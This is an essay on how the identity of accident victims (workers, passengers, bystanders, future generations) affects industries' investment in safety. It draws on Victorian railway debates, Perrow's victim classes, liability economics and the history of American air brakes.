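# Who Bears the Risk: How the Identity of Accident Victims Affects Investment in Safety

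## The claim that safety follows the status of the victims

The elite-victim hypothesis is that an industry invests more in safety when powerful people could be among its victims. It also implies that the same industry may tolerate a hazard for decades if the victims are workers, foreigners, people living downwind or people not yet born. Investment in safety means any money, time or output that an operator gives up to prevent harm, for example by fitting better brakes, inspecting more often, letting crews rest or running a slower schedule.

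The elite-victim hypothesis builds on the economic idea of an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A mill owner who pollutes a river pays for dye and labour but not for the fish he kills, so he has little reason to stop. The hypothesis adds that it matters which other people bear the cost.

### Sydney Smith and the burned bishop

Sydney Smith, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral and a famous wit, made an early version of this claim after a railway accident in France. On 8 May 1842, the leading locomotive of a train from Versailles to Paris broke an axle. The carriages, in which the railway had locked the passengers, ran into the wreck and caught fire. At least 52 people died, and some estimates are as high as 200. English railways also locked their passengers in, and Smith predicted that nobody would fix the problem until a bishop had burned.

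The Spectator paraphrased the prediction in June 1847, after Bishop Philpotts narrowly escaped harm on the Great Western Railway when the floor of his carriage caught fire. Railway managers had been insisting on a perfect alarm signal. The magazine remarked that the directors had now proved by experiment that bishops are not fireproof, and would presumably allow a rough signal, at least for bishops. The remark was a joke about what ought to happen, and it is not evidence that the railway changed anything.

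The prediction had already failed as a forecast. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the Earl of Ripon, who presided over the Board of Trade, answered a question about locked carriages on 24 May 1842, sixteen days after the fire. He had found that only the Great Western locked both sides of its carriages, and the inspector-general of railways had told him that the practice was very dangerous and had no possible advantage. He had therefore written to the directors of the railway companies inviting them to give it up, which was all the law allowed him to do. Four days later, The Spectator's *Ignis Fatuus* reported that the Great Western had agreed to stop locking its carriages, although no bishop had been harmed.

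Too many explanations fit the quick response to tell which one is right. Peers rode the trains themselves (the Lord Chancellor had travelled in a locked carriage since the accident, though apparently without alarm). Passengers could refuse to buy tickets, and Smith claimed that women were already refusing. The connection between the locked doors and the deaths was obvious. Unlocking a door also costs very little, whoever the passengers are.

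*Ignis Fatuus* also contains a comparison that is awkward for the hypothesis. It complains that the English had long been content to drown or blow up in ships with drunken masters and unsound boilers, which fits the hypothesis well enough if the drowned were mostly sailors. But it says much the same of the railways, where people had jumped from trains, sat in carriages next to the engine and travelled under cuttings that collapsed, and the fatal accidents had produced little beyond newspaper paragraphs. Those passengers came from the same travelling public that the locked doors endangered, and their status had not changed by May 1842. The new development was that some forty people had burned together in a locked train. *Ignis Fatuus* even doubts that unlocking the doors would save lives on balance, since nervous or impatient passengers might now climb out of moving carriages. It is a satirist's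 account and offers no counts, so it is only a contemporary's impression.

Sir Robert Peel, the Prime Minister, opposed a law on the subject. He told the Commons that public opinion would set the companies right, and he joked about old ladies and ecclesiastics too timid to sit behind a locked door. In *The Locking-in Controversy*, a letter that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in December 1842, Smith replied that he had been thinking only of Peel. He imagined the minister kicking in vain inside an overturned carriage until only ashes remained for the parish church of Tamworth. The burned bishop was meant to move other people because of his status, whereas this image was meant to move Peel himself because he could change the rule.

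### Perrow's four classes of victim

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow supplied terms for describing accident victims. The book is mainly about technology and organization, but Perrow also asks who would get hurt. He calls a system interactively complex when separate failures can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled when trouble in one part quickly has major effects on the others. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, the title means that accidents are normal for a system with these features, even if they are rare, because the features make it inherently vulnerable.

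First-party victims are the operators of a system, such as train crews or miners. Second-party victims are passengers and others inside the system who do not operate it. Third-party victims are bystanders with no part in the system, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. Perrow holds that from the first class to the fourth, the number of people rises geometrically, compensation for the risk falls, and the risks become less well known.

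A nuclear power station illustrates this reasoning. A small crew runs it, many thousands of people live around it, and there is no obvious limit to how many will one day live near its waste. The crew earns wages for accepting the danger. A neighbour may get nothing from the plant except electricity, which people far away also get, and a child not yet born cannot bargain for compensation. The crew also trains on the equipment and hears about near misses, while nobody can tell a future resident what dose to expect. This is only a tendency, since an explosion in a coal mine can kill hundreds of first-party victims and nobody above ground.

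Perrow used the classes to rank technologies by their potential for catastrophe, leaving out first-party victims and counting more than 100 second-party deaths as a catastrophe. Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and accidents with recombinant DNA ranked worst because of what they could do to third and fourth parties. Chemical plants and toxic cargoes ranked some way below them, with deaths normally in the hundreds. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. This is an argument about which risks people should accept, and it does not by itself predict which risks an industry will try to reduce.

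Perrow's account also has a serious gap, because it covers only victims of accidents and expressly leaves out what he calls "run of the mill pollution". *Book Review Normal Accidents* points out that this excludes the main harms of burning fossil fuels, because they are diffuse and happen by design. Each step in such damage is too small to count as an accident. Perrow does mention pollution as an externality, but he also includes large accidents, the enfeeblement of the working class and the rebuilding after a dam failure, which makes the category too broad to explain much. Leaving out routine pollution is odd because he counts the unborn among the victims, and slow contamination is one of the most likely ways to injure them.

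The classes of victims still apply despite this objection. A smokestack can harm stokers, people downwind and children not yet born, just as an exploding tank can. But the restriction to accidents has to be dropped, because a study confined to accidents would miss the neglect of diffuse harms. These are harms spread so thinly over many people that no one victim has much reason or ability to act, and the elite-victim hypothesis predicts the worst neglect for them.

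Dropping the restriction also shows how varied the third class is. One bystander dies when a plant blows up, and his family knows the name of the company by evening. Another develops lung disease forty miles downwind and may never connect it with the plant. Both are third parties, but only the first family has anyone to sue. The victim's position in the system, the victim's standing and the visibility of the cause are therefore separate facts to record.

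### Airlines and ships

Perrow comes closest to the elite-victim hypothesis when he compares commercial aviation with shipping. He calls shipping "error-inducing", meaning that the arrangement of its parts generates errors and defeats attempts to reduce them. He classes passenger aviation as error-reducing.

Part of the difference between aviation and shipping lies in incentives. *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a thread on the gCaptain forum for mariners, goes through the relevant passages of Perrow's book. For aviation, Perrow lists a pilots' union, members of Congress who fly, easily identified victims and culprits, easy access to the courts, and elastic demand, so frightened passengers can stay away. He thought the airlines were "uniquely favored to support safety efforts" because their profits depend on safety. The identifiable victims at sea, he writes, are "low status, unorganized or poorly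 organized". The victims of pollution and toxic spills are anonymous and random, and the effects reach them late. He adds that elites do not sail on Liberian tankers. By his account, technical fixes at sea had simply raised the pressure to produce.

The contrast between airlines and shipping is persuasive, but the four classes of victims explain little of it. Pilots and seafarers are both first-party victims, and Perrow's explanation depends on pilots having a strong union and seafarers lacking one. His ranking of catastrophes then leaves out the seafarers, because it ignores first parties. It is also hard to say whose interests led the airlines to improve safety. Pilots die in the same crashes as passengers, so whatever the union wins for its members protects passengers too, including members of Congress. The two industries also differ in their machinery, regulators and traffic control,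 all of which matter in Perrow's own theory, and two cases are not enough to separate these causes.

One mariner on the forum also objected that elites do not use commercial airlines either. Another replied that any American whose job pays for air travel is an elite compared with a junior bilge cleaner from the Philippines. Both have a point, and the disagreement matters for any test of the hypothesis because "elite" can mean the few people who run a country or the much larger number whose complaints a company or legislature has to answer. The second definition is easier to defend and makes the hypothesis much less dramatic.

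A third contributor objected to the whole comparison. He argued that the major American passenger airlines are the top of their industry, and that some cargo pilots fly aircraft badly in need of repair, just as some tug crews sail in tugs that are. If he is right, it is better to compare cases within one industry, where the machines and the regulator are roughly the same but the people on board differ. Passenger and cargo flights in the United States come close to meeting these conditions, as do the different classes of traveller on a sinking ship.

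### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Perrow's list and Smith's jokes run together three mechanisms, each of which could be true without the others.

Self-exposure means that the decision-maker, or the decision-maker's family, could be harmed. The members of Congress who fly are examples, as is Peel in his overturned carriage. Fear or first-hand experience is enough to motivate them, without a vote or lawsuit. It would count against this explanation if, among otherwise similar operations, safety were no better where the people in charge use the service than where they never do. So would managers neglecting a hazard they work beside. The Lord Chancellor's untroubled journey hints at this problem, because exposure changes nothing for someone who does not feel in danger.

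Victim power is the victims' ability to penalize the decision-maker through votes, courts, unions, wages or purchases. Pilots have this power, but Perrow's seafarers do not. Smith's bishop is probably another example, because his colleagues sat in the House of Lords and could act after he was burned. If a mine has a strong union and an owner who never goes underground, victim power gives a reason to expect it to be safer, but self-exposure does not. The claim would be doubtful if a new law or union made deaths much more expensive for employers and neither spending nor deaths then changed, or if places without the law improved just as fast. However, workers can use their power for other things, so a union that takes higher pay in place of better ventilation is not necessarily weak.

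Traceability is how easily people can tie a harm to a known victim and a known cause. A long latency, meaning a long delay between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm, reduces it. The rich and the powerful breathe polluted city air too, so if they leave it dirty, self-exposure has failed to make them act, and poor traceability could explain why. Heavy spending on a harm that nobody can link to any particular person would be evidence against the traceability explanation. So would an industry that carries on as before when the cause of a harm becomes plain, for instance through a new laboratory test, and the victims stay the same.

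These mechanisms also depend on one another. Access to the courts does little for a victim who cannot name a defendant, and a formal model can combine power and traceability into a single number, the share of the harm that the decision-maker pays for. But evidence for one mechanism is not necessarily evidence for the others. If injured workers win the right to sue and their workplaces become safer, that supports the claim that victims' power matters, but it does not show whether the directors were ever afraid for themselves.

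### Counting the dead

Comparisons of this kind need a fatality rate, which is deaths divided by a measure of exposure, such as worker-years or passenger-miles. The result can depend on which measure is used. The newspaper that reprinted Smith's letter to Peel also carried a reassuring report from the *Liverpool Times* that 18,246,265 people had travelled by railway in Great Britain and Ireland in 1841, with one accident for every 145,963 of them. That works out at about 125 accidents. This is an accident rate for passengers and does not measure the danger to a man who worked on the trains every day.

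A fatality rate also measures results, whereas the hypothesis is about effort. Seafaring might kill more people than flying even if shipowners tried just as hard as airlines, because the sea is dangerous. A better test is to see how a rate changes when the likely victims change and the hazard does not, or to compare how much operators will spend to prevent one death in each group.

For rare disasters even that may not be enough. Suppose one plant kills one worker every year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand neighbours. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but the second has about a 99% chance of going a decade without any deaths. For third-party risks like this, the death record is nearly useless, and the evidence has to come from budgets, rules and inspections.

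## Economic and political theory of who gets protected

Economists treat safety as something a firm buys. Let x be the amount the firm spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident. The probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. An accident does harm worth H in money, and w is the internalized share, the fraction of H that the firm ends up paying for. A firm that cares only about money chooses the x that minimizes

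x + w p(x) H.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls the level of care at w = 1 efficient because it minimizes the cost of prevention plus the expected harm, whoever bears that harm.

Suppose that p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars, and that H is $100 million. Without care, the risk is 10%. The firm spends on care until the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected payments, which happens at x = ln(10w).

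| Internalized share w | Spending on care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.30 million | 1% | $1 million | $3.30 million |
| 0.2 | $0.69 million | 5% | $5 million | $5.69 million |
| 0.05 | nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |

When w is below 0.1, even the first dollar spent on care saves the firm less than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing. Above that point, halving w doubles the risk. The exact figures depend on the curve chosen for p(x), but for any curve of this general shape, a lower w reduces spending or leaves it at zero.

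### Several groups of victims

The harm usually falls on several groups, so w is the average of their shares, weighted by how much harm each group suffers. Suppose passengers would suffer $20 million of the harm and recover all of it, while neighbours would suffer $80 million and recover nothing. Then w is 0.2, the firm spends $0.69 million on safety, and the risk is 5%. The firm spends this money only because passengers can recover their losses, but it makes the neighbours safer too.

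The neighbours benefit only because one precaution protects both groups. If the firm could protect each group separately on the same terms, it would still spend $0.69 million on the passengers but nothing on the neighbours, whose risk would stay at 10%. A sound boiler protects everyone near it, so people of low status can be safe because they are near people of high status. The elite-victim hypothesis is therefore easier to test on precautions like a padded seat, which protects only the person sitting in it.

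Poor traceability and weak victim power compound each other. If victims can identify the responsible firm half the time, and then recover 40% of their losses, w is only 0.2. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are not caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A laboratory test that identifies the source of a poison helps only with the second problem.

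Self-exposure needs a term of its own, because an owner's fear for himself is not a payment to anyone. Suppose that w is 0.05 and the owner works beside the hazard, and that he counts his own death as a loss of $10 million. He then spends $0.41 million instead of nothing, and the risk falls from 10% to 6.7%. (The same term would apply to an AI developer who thought that an accident could kill him too.)

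### Danger pay and the economists' reply

Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that wages vary with the hardship and dirtiness of the work. Economists apply the same reasoning to danger. If workers know that one mine is more dangerous than another, its owner has to pay more to attract them and can save on wages by making the mine safer.

Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, put the value of a "statistical life" in the United States at about $11 million. This is the total extra pay that a large group of workers receives for small risks that add up to one expected death. In 2019, injuries at work killed about 1 in 25,000 full-time workers in American private industry. At $11 million per expected death, the average worker would receive about $440 a year for that risk. Employers owe this money before anyone dies,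 so they cannot escape it by going bankrupt after an accident.

Economists can therefore reply to the elite-victim hypothesis that a high fatality rate among workers does not prove neglect, because informed workers may have accepted the risk in return for pay. Even the firm with w = 1 leaves a 1% risk of an accident, since reducing it further would cost more than the harm prevented. A law that requires the firm to reduce the risk further may lower the wages of some workers who would rather have the money than the extra safety.

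This reply assumes that workers know the risk, that they can find another job, and that wages respond to how careful the particular firm is. Kniesner and Viscusi note that not every worker has to be well informed about the risk, because those on the verge of leaving have the most influence on the wage. They also cite a survey of chemical workers whose estimates of the danger matched the industry's injury rate. But the wage studies deal mostly with injuries, because researchers can seldom tie an illness with a long latency to a job, so they provide little evidence on whether workers receive extra pay for breathing a dust that will kill them in thirty years.

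The assumption that workers have other jobs to choose from is weaker. Where unemployment is high, a worker who refuses a dangerous job may find no safe one, and the wage premium for risk shrinks. Some groups also face worse offers. In the studies that Kniesner and Viscusi review, Black workers in the United States ran greater risks of death than white workers and received less compensation for them. The same was true of legal Mexican immigrants compared with native workers, especially if they spoke little English. A greater willingness to take risks does not easily explain these gaps.

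The size of the premium is disputed. Dorman and Boden, in *Risk without reward*, call the idea that wages fully compensate workers for hazards a myth. One analysis that Kniesner and Viscusi discuss estimated that the true value of a statistical life was 70–80% lower than published figures, which were inflated by journals' preference for certain results. Viscusi's own correction, using better data on deaths, gives $11.4 million if he includes every estimate in each article, but $4.4 million if he includes only the estimate each article's authors preferred. A firm facing the smaller figure has much less reason to prevent deaths.

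Even if all the assumptions hold, the reply implies much of what the hypothesis claims, because richer workers demand more money for the same risk. Viscusi and a colleague extrapolated from American wages and national incomes to estimate an average value per statistical life of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. At those values, a firm that paid full danger money everywhere would still have about sixty times as much financial reason to prevent a death in a rich country as in a poor one. The poor workers' consent may make this arrangement fairer, but they are still less well protected.

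Unions can raise danger pay because they know more about the hazards than new recruits do and bargain for everyone. Without a union, each miner may leave it to someone else to demand a ventilation fan, since a fan that clears the air for one miner clears it for the others. Of ten American studies of pay for fatal risks, eight found a higher premium for union members and two found no significant difference. Studies from other countries gave weaker results. A higher premium gives employers a reason to remove the danger, but these studies do not show whether they did so.

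### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers can penalize a firm by leaving if they know about the danger and have an alternative. Airline passengers have trouble judging the danger. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that crashes are too rare for passengers to rank the mainstream airlines by their crash records, and that even professionals cannot say exactly how training or maintenance affects the risk. An airline that spent more on safety could not easily persuade passengers to pay for it.

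Airlines also lose less business after a crash than one might expect. Savage cites an American study covering 1960 to 1985, in which the airline lost bookings equal to 10–15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan the loss was about 22% a month for two and a half months. These figures may understate the damage if airlines cut fares to win passengers back, and passengers do avoid an airline once it is notorious. Still, the losses seem too small to explain on their own why flying is so safe. Bystanders cannot apply this pressure at all, because they have no purchases to withdraw.

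Bystanders can sometimes sue instead. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, which the model minimizes at w = 1. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident he causes. Under the negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the law required. Either rule can induce efficient care if victims can identify the injurer and prove their case, and if he can afford to pay. Compensation laws relax the requirement of proof by making employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault.

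Courts are an expensive way to raise w. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimate that each dollar product liability transfers to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted where customers and regulators already put strong pressure on manufacturers. Their argument about buyers is much less persuasive for people who live downwind of a factory and have no market pressure to rely on.

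A regulator can require a level of care directly, without settling who pays, but the rule still needs a penalty. In the example, a firm with w = 0.2 would be $0.81 million worse off if it raised its spending to the efficient $2.30 million, so it will comply only if it expects to lose more than that by disobeying. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $8.1 million. Inspectors also have to know what to require, and the firm often understands its machinery better than they do. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, weighs this gap in knowledge and the administrative costs against two weaknesses of liability: injurers may be unable to pay, and victims may never sue.

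### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) explains that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000, since he loses everything in both cases. His other example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. If an accident would do $2 billion of harm, the utility could pay for at most 5% of it, so its w cannot exceed 0.05. It may therefore run the plant carelessly, and it may build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay for the whole risk.

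A firm cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth, whoever the victims are. Once it has lost everything, further deaths add nothing to what it pays, even if the victims are powerful. Powerful victims can still affect its incentive to invest in safety through penalties that do not depend on the firm's money, such as prison for its managers.

The negligence rule reduces the problem, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. If the harm is again $100 million, a firm with assets of $40 million would spend $1.39 million on care under strict liability, leaving a 2.5% risk of an accident. Under the negligence rule, it would spend the required $2.30 million to avoid liability. But a firm with less than about $37 million would ignore the standard and risk being held liable. Shavell assumes here that care takes effort and does not use up the injurer's assets, and MacMinn (2002),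 in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the comparison between the two rules depends on this assumption.

Insurance does not reliably fix the problem either. If the man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne himself, so he may well not buy it. The law can require him to buy insurance, and he will then take efficient care if the insurer can see how careful he is and charge him accordingly. If it cannot, in Shavell's model he will take no care, because his own money is no longer at risk.

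Airlines provide some evidence that firms with little to lose take less care. An airline close to bankruptcy can save on maintenance now and leave the cost of a crash to its creditors and victims. Savage describes a study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, in which a fall in operating margin of one standard deviation from the average was associated with 7.5% more accidents. The relationship held for small and medium-sized airlines but not for large ones. A Canadian study of small airlines found the opposite relationship with margins, although airlines whose debts exceeded their assets did have worse safety records. Crashes can also cause financial losses, so the direction of causation is uncertain.

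### Why a small group with a lot at stake often wins

Most of these channels depend on laws that someone has to get passed. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why a large group with a common interest may fail to act on it. Suppose smoke costs each of a million residents $50 a year, or $50 million in all, and ten factories could stop it for $2 million each. A resident who gives up a day worth $100 to campaign loses more than he could gain, and if the others campaign, he gets the clean air anyway. Each factory has $2 million at stake and can afford a lobbyist. The factories may therefore prevail, even though the residents stand to lose more than twice as much in total.

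Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes the corollary that interest-group politics will systematically underrepresent citizens' interest in a clean environment. In the model, citizens' inaction keeps w low.

Olson's argument depends on the size of a group and how much each member has at stake, so its predictions sometimes differ from those of the elite-victim hypothesis. Rich residents who breathe the smoke have the same incentive as poor ones to leave the campaigning to others, unless a few of them have so much at stake that they will pay for the whole campaign. Three hundred miners in one village know one another and have their lives at stake, so they should find it easier to organize than a million city dwellers, though they may still lack the money and votes to win. Wansley (2015) describes the strongest interest groups as both concentrated and wealthy, and recommends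 that reformers who face one such group recruit another to oppose it. By that reasoning, a few powerful victims could be useful allies for a large number of weak ones.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered how costs are distributed. In a book that DeLong (1982) reviews in *Models of Regulation*, Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics, according to whether a policy's benefits and costs are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The safety examples below are illustrations and do not come from Wilson.

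| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | A safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | A miners' union demands roof supports that the mine owners must buy |
| Concentrated | Spread out | Client politics | Taxpayers fund a rescue station for one fishing port |
| Spread out | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | A few factories must clean the smoke that a whole city breathes |
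| Spread out | Spread out | Majoritarian politics | All drivers must obey a speed limit that protects all road users |

Legislatures pass clean-air laws even though Olson's reasoning suggests that the factories should usually win in the third row. Wilson explains this by arguing that a political entrepreneur, such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, can rouse the public on behalf of people who would not organize themselves, often by using a scandal or a disaster. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because one can explain a law's passage or failure afterwards by saying that an entrepreneur did or did not appear.

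Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, raised a different objection, that often nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. This is a serious problem for hazards with a long latency. Future cancer patients cannot lobby as a group if none of them knows they will get cancer, while the factory's owners already know the price of the filter. The delay also makes the harm cheaper for the owners, because a payment due in forty years has a lower present value than the same payment due tomorrow.

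### Rival explanations

Passengers may be better protected than workers for reasons unrelated to their status. Four such explanations recur, and evidence for the hypothesis has to rule them out.

**Some safety devices also raise profit.** A valve that stops a poisonous leak also saves the chemical that would have leaked. Savage notes that a crash destroys an expensive aircraft, so cutting precautions below a certain level raises an airline's own costs. In the worked example, a firm that would lose $50 million of its own equipment spends $1.61 million on care and cuts the risk to 2%, even if it pays the victims nothing. It helps to know whether operators also bought devices that saved lives without saving money, and whether they bought the profitable ones before anyone important was in danger.

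Officials respond to deaths that people can blame on them. In DeLong's account of Wilson's book, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration worries more about approving a drug that deforms babies or causes cancer than about patients who die waiting for approval of a drug that might have saved them. Those patients may be just as rich and well connected as those a bad drug would harm, but their families cannot show that the delay killed them.

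A single crash that kills a hundred people attracts far more attention than a hundred separate deaths. Savage cites a 1978 survey of thirty common risks in which commercial aviation inspired the most dread, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles. Liability, however, can give firms a weaker incentive to prevent large disasters, because they can't pay more than they have. At $11 million per death, a firm with $200 million can pay in full for a single death, but for only 18% of the harm if a hundred people die together. Comparing disasters of similar size that killed different kinds of people, such as a hundred miners and a hundred first-class passengers, would help separate the effect of attention from that of the victims' status.

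The Great Western may have unlocked its carriage doors in 1842 because this protection was cheap. Cheaper protection can also lower the death rate without any change in spending. If an invention doubles the effect of each dollar, so that p(x) = 0.1e^(−2x), the firm with w = 0.2 still spends $0.69 million, but its risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who saw only the accident record would think the firm had started to care more about its victims.

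## Passengers and brakemen on American railroads

In the late nineteenth century, American railroads ran passenger and freight trains over the same tracks and under the same managers. A passenger train crash could kill travellers of every class, while a freight train crash usually killed only the crew. Railroads therefore allow a comparison within one industry, unlike the contrast between airlines and ships. If the status of victims affects investment in safety, a device that saves lives on both kinds of train should reach passenger trains first.

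Passenger trains got air brakes before freight trains did. George Westinghouse first patented the air brake in 1869. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, cites federal figures showing that in 1889, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars. The elite-victim hypothesis predicts this pattern, but passenger and freight trains also differed in ways other than who was on board.

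### How brakemen died

Most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. If he mistimed this, the cars could crush his hand or body.

Each car also had a hand brake, which a brakeman tightened by turning a wheel on the roof. When the engineer whistled for brakes, the brakemen went from car to car along the top of the moving train. Some fell off, and others hit low bridges. Charles Francis Adams wrote in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) that coupling cars and falling from moving trains caused about half of the accidents to railroad employees in Massachusetts.

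Adams, who had been a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts for ten years, thought the men were partly to blame. The state had made railroads hang light guards across the track ahead of low bridges, which would rap anyone on the roof as a warning to duck. The raps annoyed the brakemen so much that on several railroads they kept destroying the guards, until the legislature made that a crime. Legislators were evidently willing to protect brakemen in the 1870s, at least with a cheap device.

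Aldrich, a historian of workplace safety, gives these deaths per thousand employees a year:

| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, falls from cars and overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

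At the 1889 rate, about one American trainman in twelve would die at work within ten years.

### Putting passengers on the same scale

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads, also counted dead passengers. *Railroad Accidents* (Richards, 1906) quotes its figures for the year to June 1904. The railroads carried 715 million passengers and killed 441 of them, or one in 1.6 million. They employed 1.3 million people and killed 3,632, or one in 360. Among the 300,000 or so employees who ran the trains or worked in the yards, 2,343 died, or one in 128.

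The passenger figure is a risk per journey and the trainman's is a risk per year, so comparing them directly exaggerates how much safer passengers were, by making the gap look thousands of times wide. If the average journey took an hour and a trainman worked 3,000 hours a year, the passenger's risk was about 0.6 deaths per million hours and the trainman's about 2.6, or four times as high. A commuter making 626 trips a year, the number Adams assumes for an annual ticket, had about a twentieth of a trainman's yearly risk.

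A rate per passenger-mile has a similar problem. Adams calculates that passengers in Massachusetts travelled about 80 million miles for each death between 1871 and 1879, excluding passengers who died through their own carelessness. Distance is a sensible measure for passengers, but men who couple cars in a yard all day are in great danger and travel almost no distance, so their death rate per mile would be enormous and would mean very little.

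Raw counts are more useful for judging where a precaution would have saved the most lives. In the seven years to September 1878, two passengers on Massachusetts railroads died in accidents beyond their control. The railroads also killed 293 employees, 98 people at level crossings, and 494 trespassers, many of whom used the tracks as a footpath.

The third-party victims at railroad crossings had political power and used it to get convenient streets. Adams complains that when a town laid out a new road, the neighbours almost always insisted that it cross the railroad on the level, over the objections of the company and public officials.

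### What a passenger disaster could do

On the evening of 26 August 1871, an express ran into the back of a local train at Revere, near Boston. The express driver saw the other train's tail lights from about 800 feet away, but his train had only hand brakes and the rails were wet. The collision killed 29 people and injured 57. Adams, who investigated it for the state, was sure that an air brake would have stopped the express in time.

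Only one railroad in Massachusetts was then making real use of the air brake. A year later the state's railroads had fitted it to 415 cars, and by September 1874 to 997. In 1877, the commissioners reported that the railroads had generally adopted it. Managers had not welcomed the change. At a meeting the commissioners called after the crash, one manager staked his professional reputation on the superiority of the hand brake. He presumably rode on his own trains, so being at risk himself had done little to change his mind.

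Adams concluded that railroads improved safety only after people died. In 1836, a train near Manchester left the rails and rolled down a bank without killing anyone, and the railways learned nothing from it. In 1874, a very similar accident at Shipton-on-Cherwell killed 34 passengers, and British companies slowly began to fit continuous brakes. But Adams may overstate the effect of the Revere accident. Usselman finds that railroads across the United States had nearly finished switching their passenger trains to air brakes by 1877, so Massachusetts may only have caught up with railroads that had switched without such a disaster.

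Adams's own examples also show that danger to passengers was often not enough to make railways adopt safety measures. The floor of Bishop Philpotts's carriage caught fire in 1847, and by 1857 the Board of Trade had counted 26 British accidents in under four years where a way of signalling to the train crew would probably have helped. None had killed many people, and the companies ignored the Board's circular. Parliament made such signals compulsory in 1868, but the managers still saw no need for them in 1874.

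American railroads heated wooden passenger cars with iron stoves. At Angola, New York, in 1867, about 41 people died in one car, most of them probably by fire. Adams thought the danger was almost as great twelve years later, because nobody had found a fully satisfactory replacement for the stoves.

The death of one prominent person did not necessarily improve safety much either. In 1830, a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former cabinet minister, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line. Adams says his death made a deep impression on the public, but he describes no new precaution that followed from it. Huskisson had ignored warnings to stay in his carriage, which made it easy to blame him.

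According to Adams, the great crashes had such power because the victims were travelling as almost every man now travelled daily. A newspaper reader could imagine himself in the last car at Revere, but was much less likely to imagine himself on the roof of a boxcar. This supports the broader meaning of "elite" as the large public whose complaints a company or legislature has to answer.

Railroads also paid more when accidents harmed passengers than when they harmed workers. The Revere accident cost the railroad more than $500,000, or about $5,800 for each person killed or injured. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before a federal liability law of 1908. Courts usually rejected a worker's claim if he had accepted the risk, a fellow employee had caused the accident, or he was partly at fault. In the model's terms, the internalized share was far higher for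 passengers.

Richards, writing for the association of railway claim agents, who settled damage claims, said that a railroad's "first and highest duty is to the passengers" and its next duty is to the freight. He did not list a duty to employees. His pamphlet is partly an appeal to them to be more careful, and he points out that most of the workers killed were from their ranks and that they bore much of the suffering.

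Contemporaries disagreed about whether the threat of damages was enough to make companies protect even passengers. Adams thought it would be unnatural if such large payments did not lead companies to buy better equipment. Two years earlier, in 1877, William Galt, a member of the British Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, had argued that companies saved more by going without the equipment than they lost in the occasional crash. Galt wanted closer government supervision, so he had a reason to stress that liability was weak, but the resistance to alarm signals supports his view.

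### Why freight trains waited

The most serious rival explanation is that the early air brake did not work on long trains. In the automatic version of 1872, a pipe carried compressed air from the locomotive to every car, and pressure in the pipe held the brakes off. To stop, the engineer let air out of the pipe. The fall in pressure opened a valve on each car, and air from a small tank pushed the brakes on. If the train broke in two, the pipe emptied and the brakes went on by themselves.

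On a long freight train, the pressure at the front fell well before the pressure at the rear. The front cars slowed while the rear cars were still running freely, which sent shocks through the whole train. The defect also endangered passengers. Adams puts the practical limit of Westinghouse's original, non-automatic brake at about twelve cars. In October 1878, an excursion train of 21 cars with that brake derailed at Wollaston, near Boston. The rear cars crushed the front ones, and at least 19 people died.

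The number and ownership of freight cars also made air brakes harder to adopt. In 1889, the railroads had slightly more than a million freight cars, about forty for every passenger car. These cars moved between companies, so one train might contain cars from many owners. A single car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it, so a company that equipped its own cars gained little until the others did the same. Usselman argues that most railroads fitted air brakes to freight trains only after the industry had found ways to act together on new technology.

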